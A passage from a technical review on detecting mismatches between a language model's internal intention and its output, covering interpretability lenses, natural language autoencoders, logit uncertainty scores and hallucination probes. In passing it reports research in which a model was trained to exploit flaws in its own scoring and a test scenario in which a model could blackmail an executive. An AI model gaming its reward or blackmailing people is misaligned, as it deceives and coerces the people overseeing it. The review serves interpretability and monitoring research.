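This kind of check may catch the wrong emoji only after the model has written it. If the output layer makes the substitution, the middle layers can react to it only at the next position, just as "BUT" came after the prefilled option.

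Words in the readout can also have other causes. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think of something while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the readout anyway, and "damn" appeared with it in 82 percent of trials. In the base model, the version before chat training, "damn" appeared in 30 percent. The word may be a reaction to failure, but the researchers point out that the instruction alone might produce it.

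### Describing a vector in sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the ranked list with a written description. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a vector in place of one word of a fixed prompt and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the squared difference between the two:

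$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\ell - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h_\ell)$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and $z$ is the description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description allows a closer reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse. Nobody has to label what any vector means.

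This goal does not require the description to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passage leading up to each vector. They asked Claude for the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. Checking the output requires a description of what comes next, but the verbalizer may have learned to guess likely continuations itself. When it writes that a verse about a carrot will end in "rabbit", that might be the target model's plan or the verbalizer's own guess.

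The researchers tested this case by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, then added the difference to the target model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time and some endings were garbled. Still, the description had captured something that affects the choice of rhyme.

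They measure accuracy as the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \bar h_\ell\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h_\ell$ is the average vector. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The initial training on summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the description contains the detail a check needs. In the toy model with coordinates (sea, horse, emoji), the plain horse state is (0, 5, 5), and the seahorse state after normalization is (1.81, 4.83, 4.83). If the verbalizer describes the seahorse state as "horse emoji" and the reconstructor returns the plain horse vector, the squared error is only about 7 percent of the state's squared length, but the description omits everything that distinguishes the requested animal from the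 substitute.

The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. False claims stayed about equally common throughout training. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge individual claims.

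This pattern is a problem for a substitution check. A general claim such as "an emoji of a sea animal" is likely to be right, but a fish emoji also fits it. The check needs the specific animal, and specific details are the ones most often invented.

Even an odd description may be correct. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* says that a description mentioning dogs when the text is a baking recipe is unlikely to be a true account of the model's computation, but it does not call the description false. If a description mentions a seahorse while the model is writing about a dolphin, the verbalizer may have invented the seahorse, or the mention may be an early sign of an error.

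The choice of layer matters here too. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its own scoring system. The output of an autoencoder placed just before the middle of the model described this aim. The output of autoencoders placed two-thirds of the way through the model did not describe it, but often mentioned particular habits that followed from it.

### An expression that has no token

The Jacobian lens gives each token one direction, so a seahorse emoji can appear only as a combination of other things. The toy vocabulary of a horse emoji (0, 1, 1), a fish emoji (1, 0, 1) and the word "seahorse" (1, 1, 0) shows what this means. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the lens leaves vectors unchanged. The plain horse state (0, 5, 5) is exactly five times the horse emoji. The seahorse state is a mixture:

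$$(3, 8, 8) = 6.5\,(0,1,1) + 1.5\,(1,0,1) + 1.5\,(1,1,0)$$

In both states, the horse emoji is at the top of the list and the model writes it. A check that compares only the top entry with the output will therefore miss the substitution. The readout shows the same substitute as the output because both are limited to the same vocabulary.

The full mixture does separate the two states, since only one contains the fish and the word "seahorse". Gurnee and colleagues use this kind of decomposition, approximating a vector by a sum of token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. In the middle layers, these sums explain no more than 10 percent of the variance beyond what random directions would explain, but that part has most of the influence on what the model reports.

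A mixture of concepts doesn't show how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight". Similarly, "horse emoji" with "seahorse" might mean a seahorse emoji, or it might mean a plain horse emoji in a conversation about seahorses, in which case a horse emoji would be the correct output.

Emoji made of several byte tokens add a practical difficulty. In one display of their results, the researchers removed character fragments that a screen cannot draw. This makes the list easier to read, but it may remove the important entries for an emoji.

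The researchers also built two extensions for expressions longer than one token. The first, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it, without using the word itself. The researchers ran the target model on these passages, averaged its vectors at the last position to get $\mu_w$, and computed a direction:

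$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The difference $\mu_w - \mu$ distinguishes the moment before this word from the moment before any other. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors vary, and its inverse reduces the weight of directions along which they vary a lot regardless of the word. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable.

On a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens found only "phot", while the template lens found the whole word. Over 126 questions, the Jacobian lens got much worse when the hidden word was split into more tokens, and the template lens stayed about the same. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes finds the answer in early layers instead of the hidden step.

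In both examples the model could have written the full word, but it can't write a seahorse emoji because none exists, which makes that case harder. Still, the recipe only needs passages that lead up to an expression, even one the model can't write. An experimenter could collect passages in which a seahorse emoji would naturally come next, and others that lead up to a horse emoji, a fish emoji or the word "seahorse". These would give the missing emoji its own direction. The passages would have to describe the animal without naming it; otherwise the direction might only detect the word "seahorse" in the prompt.

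This would work for a famous missing emoji, but someone has to think of the missing expression first. Checking the output was attractive because it didn't require a list of missing expressions.

The second extension, the oracle lens, also needs no list. One model proposes phrases, a second converts each phrase into a direction, and training rewards sets of phrases whose directions add up to roughly the original vector. Anthropic built it for Claude Haiku 4.5, where it explained 31 percent of the variance on a rescaled measure. In a test scenario where a model could blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens found only "black", while the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". In most positions, the oracle lens's phrases predict the coming text, but at punctuation and the ends of messages they more often comment on the situation. In a check, the predictions are candidates for the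 intended meaning, and the comments might reveal that something is wrong.

A natural language autoencoder could write "seahorse emoji" in words. Its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it may also wrongly treat the emoji as real. If it tries to produce the emoji, it may substitute another one, as the target model does, so a program should compare only the words of the description.

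### Results on other models

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying the company's own models. The reviewer's team built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts and reproduced several results, including those on translation and misspelled words.

Their results on two-step facts were harder to interpret. Swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the hidden step. The reviewer thinks the questions were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris, so changing "France" may simply have changed "Paris" a little.

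The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. The reviewer suggests that a mistake by the team or a weaker model could explain this. The poetry failure is more worrying for a check on intention, because the rhyme was the clearest case of reading a planned word well before the model writes it.

The same team found that Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readout on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. A model whose vocabulary splits such a phrase into several tokens might represent the same idea, but the lens might be unable to show it. The way developers divide text into tokens therefore partly determines which ideas the lens can find.

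In a self-described beginner's test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller OpenAI model, the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the token that the model was about to write. Gurnee and colleagues report that their Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at this and regard that as an advantage, so the test is weak evidence about how well the lens reads intentions.

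The Jacobian lens also did worse on the second measure. That result is harder to dismiss, because the measure used the tokens one to five places ahead, where averaging over later positions ought to help. GPT-2 may be too small to represent much beyond its next few words, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. Still, anyone who wants to use the Jacobian lens on a new model should test it on that model first.

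The reviewer is convinced that the lens reads something real but expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives. He recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. An auditor investigating one strange reply can follow up a false lead and drop it, but an automatic check on every reply would interrupt users with each false positive.

### Intention or association

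According to *J-Space*, a researcher should have three things before claiming to have found a concept inside a model. These are a way to identify the concept, evidence that it affects the output, and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. A check on substitutions also needs evidence that the model was going to express the concept at this point in the text.

The user's prompt makes it difficult to read the intended meaning from the activations. In the copying experiments, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it at the top of the Jacobian lens's list in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on the concept made this only slightly more common. Telling the model not to think about the concept put it there about as often as just mentioning it. A request for a seahorse emoji contains the word "seahorse", so finding "seahorse" in the activations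 is weak evidence that the model intends to produce one.

A concept can also be present in a model's activations without affecting the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both tasks, but only the model's answer about the author depended on it.

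Interventions are therefore better evidence than lists of words. In one test, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced it with "Rugby", the model named rugby, so the readout had identified what the model was about to say.

When the intended emoji doesn't exist, the experimenter has to choose the replacement representation carefully. Removing the fish and "seahorse" parts from the toy state leaves (0, 6.5, 6.5), and the model still writes a horse. Replacing "seahorse" with "dolphin" is a better test, because a dolphin emoji exists. If the model then writes a dolphin, the "seahorse" representation was helping to choose the emoji, whereas if it still writes a horse, the model may have been representing "seahorse" only as the topic.

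Sometimes it is unclear which representation should count as the intention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 as the answer to a problem and then wrote 48. They had suspected that the model had memorized problems with wrong answers. If so, the vector just before the answer might represent 48 while earlier ones represent 24. A check that read only the last position would then miss the error, even though the model's written working gives 24.

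An experimenter could compare readouts on prompts where the intention is fairly clear:

| Prompt | What a readout of the intention should show |
|---|---|
| Asks for a seahorse emoji | a seahorse emoji |
| Asks for an emoji of the animal whose males carry the young in a pouch | a seahorse emoji |
| Asks for a horse emoji after a long conversation about seahorses | a horse emoji |
| Asks for any animal emoji except a seahorse | some other animal |

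A readout that gives "seahorse" for all four is detecting the topic. The experimenter should run matching prompts about dolphins first, since the model can write a dolphin emoji and its output gives independent evidence of what it intended. The experimenter can use those cases to fix the layer, the position and the cut-off for a match before trying the seahorse.

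## Scoring how well the output fits the intention

A mismatch score compares a model's state just before it writes something with what it then writes. The score should be high when the two differ in meaning. If $h$ is the state and $y$ is the emitted token or phrase, the general form is

$$m(h, y) = D\big(R(h),\ E(y)\big)$$

where $R$ is a readout of the state, $E$ turns the emitted text into the same kind of object, and $D$ measures how far apart the two objects are. With a natural language autoencoder, both objects would be pieces of text, and $D$ might be another model's judgement of whether they mean the same. The cheapest scores leave the state as a vector or use only the logits, which the model computes anyway.

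### Five scores on the toy model

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the emitted token's probability. In terms of logits,

$$S = -\log p_y = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

The log-sum-exp, the term with the sum, rises and falls with the overall level of the logits. Subtracting $z_y$ cancels that level, and the gap between the two highest logits ignores it too:

$$G = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$$

A score based on raw logits keeps their overall level, which softmax removes. The score can be the emitted token's logit or the log-sum-exp of all the logits. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses the log-sum-exp as an unnormalized measure of how probable the input is. Researchers often flip the sign and call the result energy, so low energy means large logits.

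Cosine similarity measures the angle between the state and the emitted token's output vector:

$$\cos(h, w_y) = \frac{w_y \cdot h}{\lVert w_y\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Read-back distance is $\lVert h - r(y)\rVert$, where $r(y)$ is the model's representation of the output after it has read it back as input.

In the toy model, the horse emoji is (0, 1, 1), state A is (0, 5, 5) and state B is (3, 8, 8). The model writes the horse emoji in both states, correctly in A and as a substitute for a seahorse in B. For the read-back distance, suppose that after reading a horse emoji, the model represents it as (0, 5, 5).

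| Score for the horse emoji | State A | State B | State B, rescaled to the length of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Raw logit | 10 | 16 | 9.67 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Read-back distance | 0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Before rescaling, surprisal and the logit gap can't tell the two states apart, and the raw logit favours the wrong case, 16 against 10. Only cosine and read-back distance rank the states correctly. After rescaling, which imitates the normalization step in real models, all five do. The raw logit changes sides because it is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors:

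$$z_y = \lVert w_y\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos(h, w_y)$$

Once every state has the same length, the logit is just a cosine weighted by the length of the token's vector.

Cosine is also flawed, because it can score a wrong output higher than the right one. If the vocabulary had a seahorse emoji at (1, 1, 1), the model would write it in state B, but its cosine with that state would be 0.94, lower than the horse's 0.97. Any cut-off that accepted the seahorse would also accept the horse.

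Information unrelated to the next token also lowers the cosine. Suppose the state has a fourth coordinate that encodes the tone of the conversation, and no token vector uses it. A plain horse state of (0, 5, 5, 2) produces the same logits as before, but its cosine with the horse emoji is 0.96, so the correct emoji now scores worse than the substitute.

A better score might use what remains of the state after subtracting its component along the emitted token. For the substitute, the remainder is (3, 0, 0, 0), which points towards the sea. For the correct horse, it is (0, 0, 0, 2), which the output layer doesn't use. In a real model, the remainder would also contain the topic, so a correct horse emoji in a conversation about seahorses would still cause a false alarm.

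Read-back distance is harder to compute than in the toy example. The model's late layers mostly represent an emoji just before the model writes it, but just after the model reads it, they mostly represent whatever comes next, so the two vectors will be far apart even when the output is right. An experimenter could measure the usual shift for existing emoji and subtract it, or compare the states in the middle layers.

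Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, built something close to this, although their method compares two numbers instead of two meanings. One is the logit of the token just chosen, and the other is the log-sum-exp at the next step, after the model has read that token. Up to a choice of sign, the difference is

$$\Delta_t = \log\sum_j e^{z_{t+1,\,j}} - z_{t,\,y_t}$$

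If the logits scored whole texts consistently, the difference between a text's score and the total over all its continuations would be zero. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Still, Minut and colleagues found that the difference correlates with factual errors, and they tested it on nine benchmarks without training a classifier.

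The slides for *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* report a detection score for Llama 3 of 68.7 percent before instruction tuning and 73.2 percent after it. Plain logit confidence scores 54.6 percent after tuning. The slides also report false alarms on punctuation and on the first words of sentences, so the method has to locate the exact answer first, which is easy when the answer is an emoji but not when it is a near synonym on the second page of a contract.

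### Why the substitute rarely looks surprising

Surprisal is poor at detecting this error because it compares the token with the model's internal state only through the output layer, which is where the substitution happens. When a model writes a horse instead of a seahorse, the horse is usually the token it rated most probable. Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token, this is always the case, so no other token could have had a lower surprisal. Surprisal is better suited to detecting tokens that someone else has put into the reply.

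Surprisal is slightly more informative for emoji made of bytes. If the opening bytes get 99 percent probability and the last byte gets 50 percent, the total surprisal is 0.01 + 0.69 = 0.70. That is high for a horse emoji, but a correct word with one equally good synonym scores almost the same.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how confident models are when they start a wrong answer. They asked Qwen and Llama models of 0.8 to 72 billion parameters short factual questions, and added up the probability of every token that could begin the correct answer $c$:

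$$P_{\text{mass}}(c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} p_v$$

They then selected wrong answers where this total was at least 0.2 but the model's first token did not belong to the correct answer. In the chat-trained Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token in these cases rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. In Llama it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. In base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Chat training on large models seems to make this kind of wrong choice less surprising.

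A model's confidence can even be higher when its answer is wrong. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B solve simple linear equations, and measured its confidence by adding up the log-probabilities of the last one to eight tokens. Higher confidence went with a greater chance of error on these equations, but with a smaller chance on their other mathematics datasets.

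### Synonyms, function words and long answers

Yeom and colleagues asked a model a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the correct answer a total probability of about 0.50, split among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131), "St" (0.115) and other forms. The most probable token was "Mos", at 0.312, so greedy decoding started a wrong answer even though the correct one was more probable overall. The output step lost the more probable meaning, although the words to express it were available.

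Splitting the correct answer's probability among several spellings is probably an uncommon cause of errors in large chat models. In those models, nearly all of that probability was on one spelling, and the wrong token was on average about one and a half times as probable as all the correct spellings together. Even in small and base models, the wrong token was on average at least as probable as the correct spellings combined, so splitting can't explain most of these errors.

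Grouping synonyms makes a score easier to interpret, but $P_{\text{mass}}$ requires a list of correct answers. A mismatch check could apply the same formula to the meaning a readout detects. It would add up the probability of every token that could begin an expression of that meaning, and flag the output if the total is low. For a seahorse emoji, the list of expressions is empty and the total is zero, however confident the model is. But whoever compiles the list must already know that the emoji doesn't exist, so a simple lookup would be enough.

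Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) grouped spellings in a simpler setting in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and used the logit lens to follow six words, such as "True" and "Incorrect", through the layers. For each word, they averaged the logits of its variants, with and without capitals or a leading space. When the model's answer was wrong, the gap between the true and false groups was narrower and less stable. A seahorse check has no such pair of groups, because the intended emoji has no logit.

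Function words make readouts difficult in another way. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applies the logit lens to vectors that represent whole texts. For a text about language models, the top six tokens from Llama were items such as "the", a comma and "in". The tokens "activations" and "representations" appeared only after a filtering step. A score that compares complete token lists may therefore mostly compare function words and punctuation. Commas also often get low probabilities for the harmless reason that many other words could have come next.

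Long answers cause a subtler problem, because the first token can be right and the answer still wrong. Yeom and colleagues report that between 16 and 47 percent of the chat models' wrong answers had a $P_{\text{mass}}$ of at least 0.2 for the correct one, with the highest share in the largest Llama. In about four fifths of these, the first token fit the correct answer. For example, one model answered "Adam Levine" when the correct answer was Adam Smith. The shared first name is weak evidence that the model intended Adam Smith. The stricter cases, in which the first token was also wrong, made up 3 to 10 percent of all wrong answers.

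Checking later tokens doesn't necessarily help. If the answer is George Washington and the model writes "George Washington Carver", the first two words match and only "Carver" shows that it's a different person. In the largest chat models, the entropy at the second token of such answers was 0.05 to 0.10, which means that one token had almost all the probability. The score has to compare the intention with the whole phrase.

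Distance between vectors cannot by itself determine which approximations are acceptable. A fish may be acceptable to a user who asks for "something like a seahorse", but a lawyer who needs "indemnity" cannot use "insurance", although the two words are close in many vector spaces. The usual solution is to ask people to judge. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) treats answers as having the same meaning if the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors exceeds 0.75, a threshold chosen using native speakers' evaluations. A substitution check would need its own threshold for each kind of use. The cosines in the toy example are not comparable with those of sentence vectors.

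### Rejecting every available option

The closest established analogue is a classifier that can output "none of the known classes". An ordinary image classifier trained on cats and dogs labels a photograph of a teapot as one or the other. To prevent this, engineers add a score for how well the input fits any class, and a threshold for rejecting inputs that fit too poorly. *E-LANG* (2022) uses energy in a similar way to decide whether a small, fast language model can handle an input or a large one is needed. It argues that energy tracks the familiarity of an input better than the top softmax probability does.

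These methods rely on unfamiliar inputs producing small logits, but a missing expression may not produce small logits. "Seahorse" and "emoji" are both familiar, and state B in the toy model had larger logits than state A until rescaling. An experimenter would have to measure whether a state with no matching token produces larger or smaller logits in a real model before choosing which side of the threshold to reject.

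To set a threshold, a developer can collect $n$ acceptable outputs, compute their mismatch scores and sort them from smallest to largest. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 acceptable outputs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. A new acceptable output from the same population then has at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, averaged over possible samples of 99. If substitutions are rare, most alarms can still be false.

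This guarantee doesn't limit how many substitutions get through, and it fails if new outputs differ from those used to set the threshold. A threshold set on horse and dolphin emoji may be useless for legal terms. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) offers a more elaborate test with formal error guarantees, which uses the whole distribution of token entropies in a reply instead of only the average and needs one pass through the model. The test still relies on the output probabilities, so it would have little to detect if the model made a substitution with ordinary confidence.

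Researchers usually summarise a score with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct output. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC covers all thresholds, so it can make a score look better than it is at any threshold a developer could use. Semantic Energy, a logit-based score, had an AUC of 0.75 for Qwen3-8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *Semantic Energy*). In that test, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of the correct answers also accepts 75 percent of the wrong ones.

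### Unnormalized logits as evidence

Spicker's claim that the output step discards information about fit resembles an argument by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. They compare a model that has seen a question three times in training, each time with a different answer, to one that has seen it 3,000 times with the same three answers in equal shares. Both may give each answer a third of the probability, but only the second has much evidence. They argue that the size of the logits reflects the amount of evidence.

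Their method, LogTokU, treats the $K$ largest logits $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ as amounts of evidence. With $\alpha_0$ as their sum and $\psi$ as the digamma function (a smooth relative of the logarithm), it computes two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\text{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

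Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when several tokens compete, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when the total evidence is small. When AU is high and EU is low, the model has learned several good continuations, as before a comma. When both are high, the model probably lacks the relevant knowledge. The reliability of a token is 1/(AU × EU).

In the toy model with $K = 3$, the correct horse in state A gets a reliability of 7.7 and the substitute in state B gets 12.9. Rescaling B lowers its reliability to 8.3, still higher than the correct horse's. After rescaling, the raw logit ranks the two correctly, but LogTokU doesn't, because the fish emoji and the word "seahorse" also have sizeable logits in state B and LogTokU counts them as evidence. Three tokens are far too few to predict what happens in a real vocabulary, but the example shows how a partial match with several tokens could look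 like knowledge.

The theory also has a gap. Ma, Chen and colleagues rewrite the training loss so that one part of it appears to restrain the size of the logits. But the slope of the loss with respect to logit $z_j$ is $p_j - t_j$, where $t_j$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. These slopes add up to zero, so training never directly pushes all the logits up or down together. Their overall level can still change as a side effect, since all tokens share the same state, and it may well track familiarity, but that has to be tested empirically.

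LogTokU has moderate empirical support. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.80 on six Llama models, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy. An automatic measure labeled each answer by its similarity to a reference answer. The labels therefore measure correctness, so a model that confidently states a misconception it has absorbed is marked wrong even though its output fits its intention.

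Semantic Energy applies the idea to repeated answers. It samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning and averages the negative logits of their tokens. The main alternative, semantic entropy, measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups, so its uncertainty score is always zero when every reply means the same thing. Ma, Pan and colleagues found that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. On these questions, Semantic Energy had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67, while the AUC for semantic entropy was always 0.5.

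A model that shows a unicorn every time someone asks for a seahorse would be another unanimous case. Semantic Energy could in principle catch it, but an AUC of 0.67 is far too low for an automatic alarm, and the labels again record whether the answer was correct. Both tests used general questions in Chinese or English, so they don't directly show how well the score works for emoji, labels or technical vocabulary.

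Later work keeps the premise but reduces the computation needed. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the combined size of the positive logits and can stop before the reply is complete. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains an open model to reproduce a closed model's answers, then uses the open model's logits. This is risky for substitutions because the open model may have tokens or habits that the closed one lacks. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) uses raw logits to rank scientific hypotheses by how good they are, not by how faithfully they are expressed.

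### Classifiers trained on hidden states

A classifier can learn a mismatch score from examples. The researcher records a model's activations, labels each output as good or bad, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The researcher doesn't have to choose a formula for the score or specify the intended meaning. The classifier detects whatever the labels measure, along with anything correlated with them.

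Piotrowski and colleagues built a classifier of this kind, LiLaVe, for mathematics problems. It reads Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last 16 tokens of a solution, in five of the model's 32 layers. A set of decision trees uses each of these 80 vectors to estimate the probability that the solution is correct, and LiLaVe averages the 80 probabilities. For each dataset, the researchers trained it on 1,000 questions, with solutions sampled at five temperatures so that they ranged from predictable to erratic. They labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right.

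| Dataset | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Model rates its own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| The same with new names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GSM-Symbolic with two extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

These AUCs show that activations contain information about errors that the output probabilities don't, or at least not in such an easily usable form. Even the first few tokens of a solution gave better-than-chance results, though that early signal may just reflect how hard the question is.

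LiLaVe transferred unevenly to new kinds of problem. When trained on grade-school problems, it had an AUC of 0.87 on linear equations and 0.84 on competition problems. When trained on competition problems, it had an AUC of only 0.72 on the grade-school set and 0.53, almost chance, on the equations. When the researchers used the score to decide which answers the model should revise, the best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the dataset. A developer who moves such a classifier to a new domain therefore has to reset the threshold, even if the classifier still ranks answers well.

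A detector of invented names comes closer to checking individual tokens. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation vector at each token and turns it into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The researchers had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for every person, date, place and citation in them. They counted any item without support as invented. Each item's score was the highest score among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

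For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87 on long factual answers, compared with 0.71 for entropy. A stronger version, which also makes small changes to the model, reached 0.90. With a threshold that flags 10 percent of the real items, the probe caught 65 percent of the invented ones, the stronger version 72 percent, and entropy 30 percent. The labels were imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged items.

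This detector transferred better than LiLaVe. The linear probe scored 0.87 on medical questions it had not trained on and 0.86 on mathematics, which contains hardly any names. However, probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a linear probe's weighted sum misses more complicated patterns. It uses a small neural network instead and reports better detection.

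Neither detector seems to depend on information about the intention that only the writing model has. Piotrowski and colleagues had Llama read solutions by a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, and applied LiLaVe to Llama's activations. The AUCs were within 0.04 of those from Phi's own activations, and on one dataset they were higher. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked nearly as well on other models' text. The simplest explanation is that the classifiers rely on the text itself, much as a reader would. Alternatively, two models might form similar intentions when they read the same prompt, in which case an open model could help check a closed one.

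In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing Spicker's idea of a signal that the output step discards. They applied singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by how strongly a matrix responds to them, to the output layer's matrix. They kept the roughly 5 percent of directions with the least influence on the logits. Removing these directions hardly changed which tokens ranked highest, but a classifier given only these directions detected wrong answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on four question sets. On two of the sets, random directions gave AUCs of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.84 to 0.89 for the chosen ones.

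The part of the state that the output layer nearly ignores does contain information about errors, but it is less clear what that information is. Hu and colleagues trained on questions that the model could answer correctly at least once in ten attempts, but tested on a mixture that included every question it never got right. A classifier that recognises unfamiliar questions would do well on that test without comparing the answer with anything. HARP also worked almost as well on one question set after training on another, but this could happen whether it checks the answer or recognises unfamiliar questions. Recognising unfamiliar questions would not help to tell whether the model meant a horse or a seahorse, since that question is a familiar one.

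### Labels for the right question

A classifier trained on correctness labels learns the wrong distinction for this purpose, because the labels mark the wrong treaty date as an error although it fits the intention, and the lucky horse as correct although it doesn't fit.

Other labels have different weaknesses. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning. This requires no correct answers, but it would not flag a model that consistently makes the same mistake, such as always producing a unicorn. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) points out that a label based on one greedy answer can misrepresent the model's usual behaviour. Suppose the user wants a dolphin, and at the last byte the model gives 50 percent to a horse, 30 percent to a fish and 20 percent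 to a dolphin. The greedy answer is a horse, so the label is "wrong", even though the model would produce a dolphin in 20 percent of samples. Training on the share of wrong samples would instead set the target at 80 percent.

An experimenter could make labels for fit with the intention by causing substitutions on purpose. For example, a user requests a dolphin emoji, but the program blocks the byte that would complete it, so the model writes its next choice, perhaps a fish. The model's state before that byte is the same with or without the block, so the emoji it writes without the block is the one it intended. That unblocked output also serves as the matching correct example. Thousands of such pairs would be easy to make.

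A classifier trained this way might learn a shortcut. In the dolphin case, the program has blocked the real token that the state points towards, and the emitted token had an unusually low probability before the block. The classifier could therefore detect the substitution from surprisal alone. In the seahorse case, no preferred token has been blocked, so this shortcut may not work. To prevent this, the experimenter should withhold the logits from the classifier, keep only pairs in which the substitute already had a fairly high probability, and test the classifier on a different category, such as food or tools, before trying it on emoji that have never existed.

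## The comparison some models already make

A language model stores activations from earlier positions, so when it reads back a horse emoji, a stored intention to write a seahorse may still be available for comparison. Spicker overlooks these activations in claiming that a substitution leaves no trace for the model to inspect. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some models do make such comparisons, at least when someone else has changed their reply.

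### A forced word

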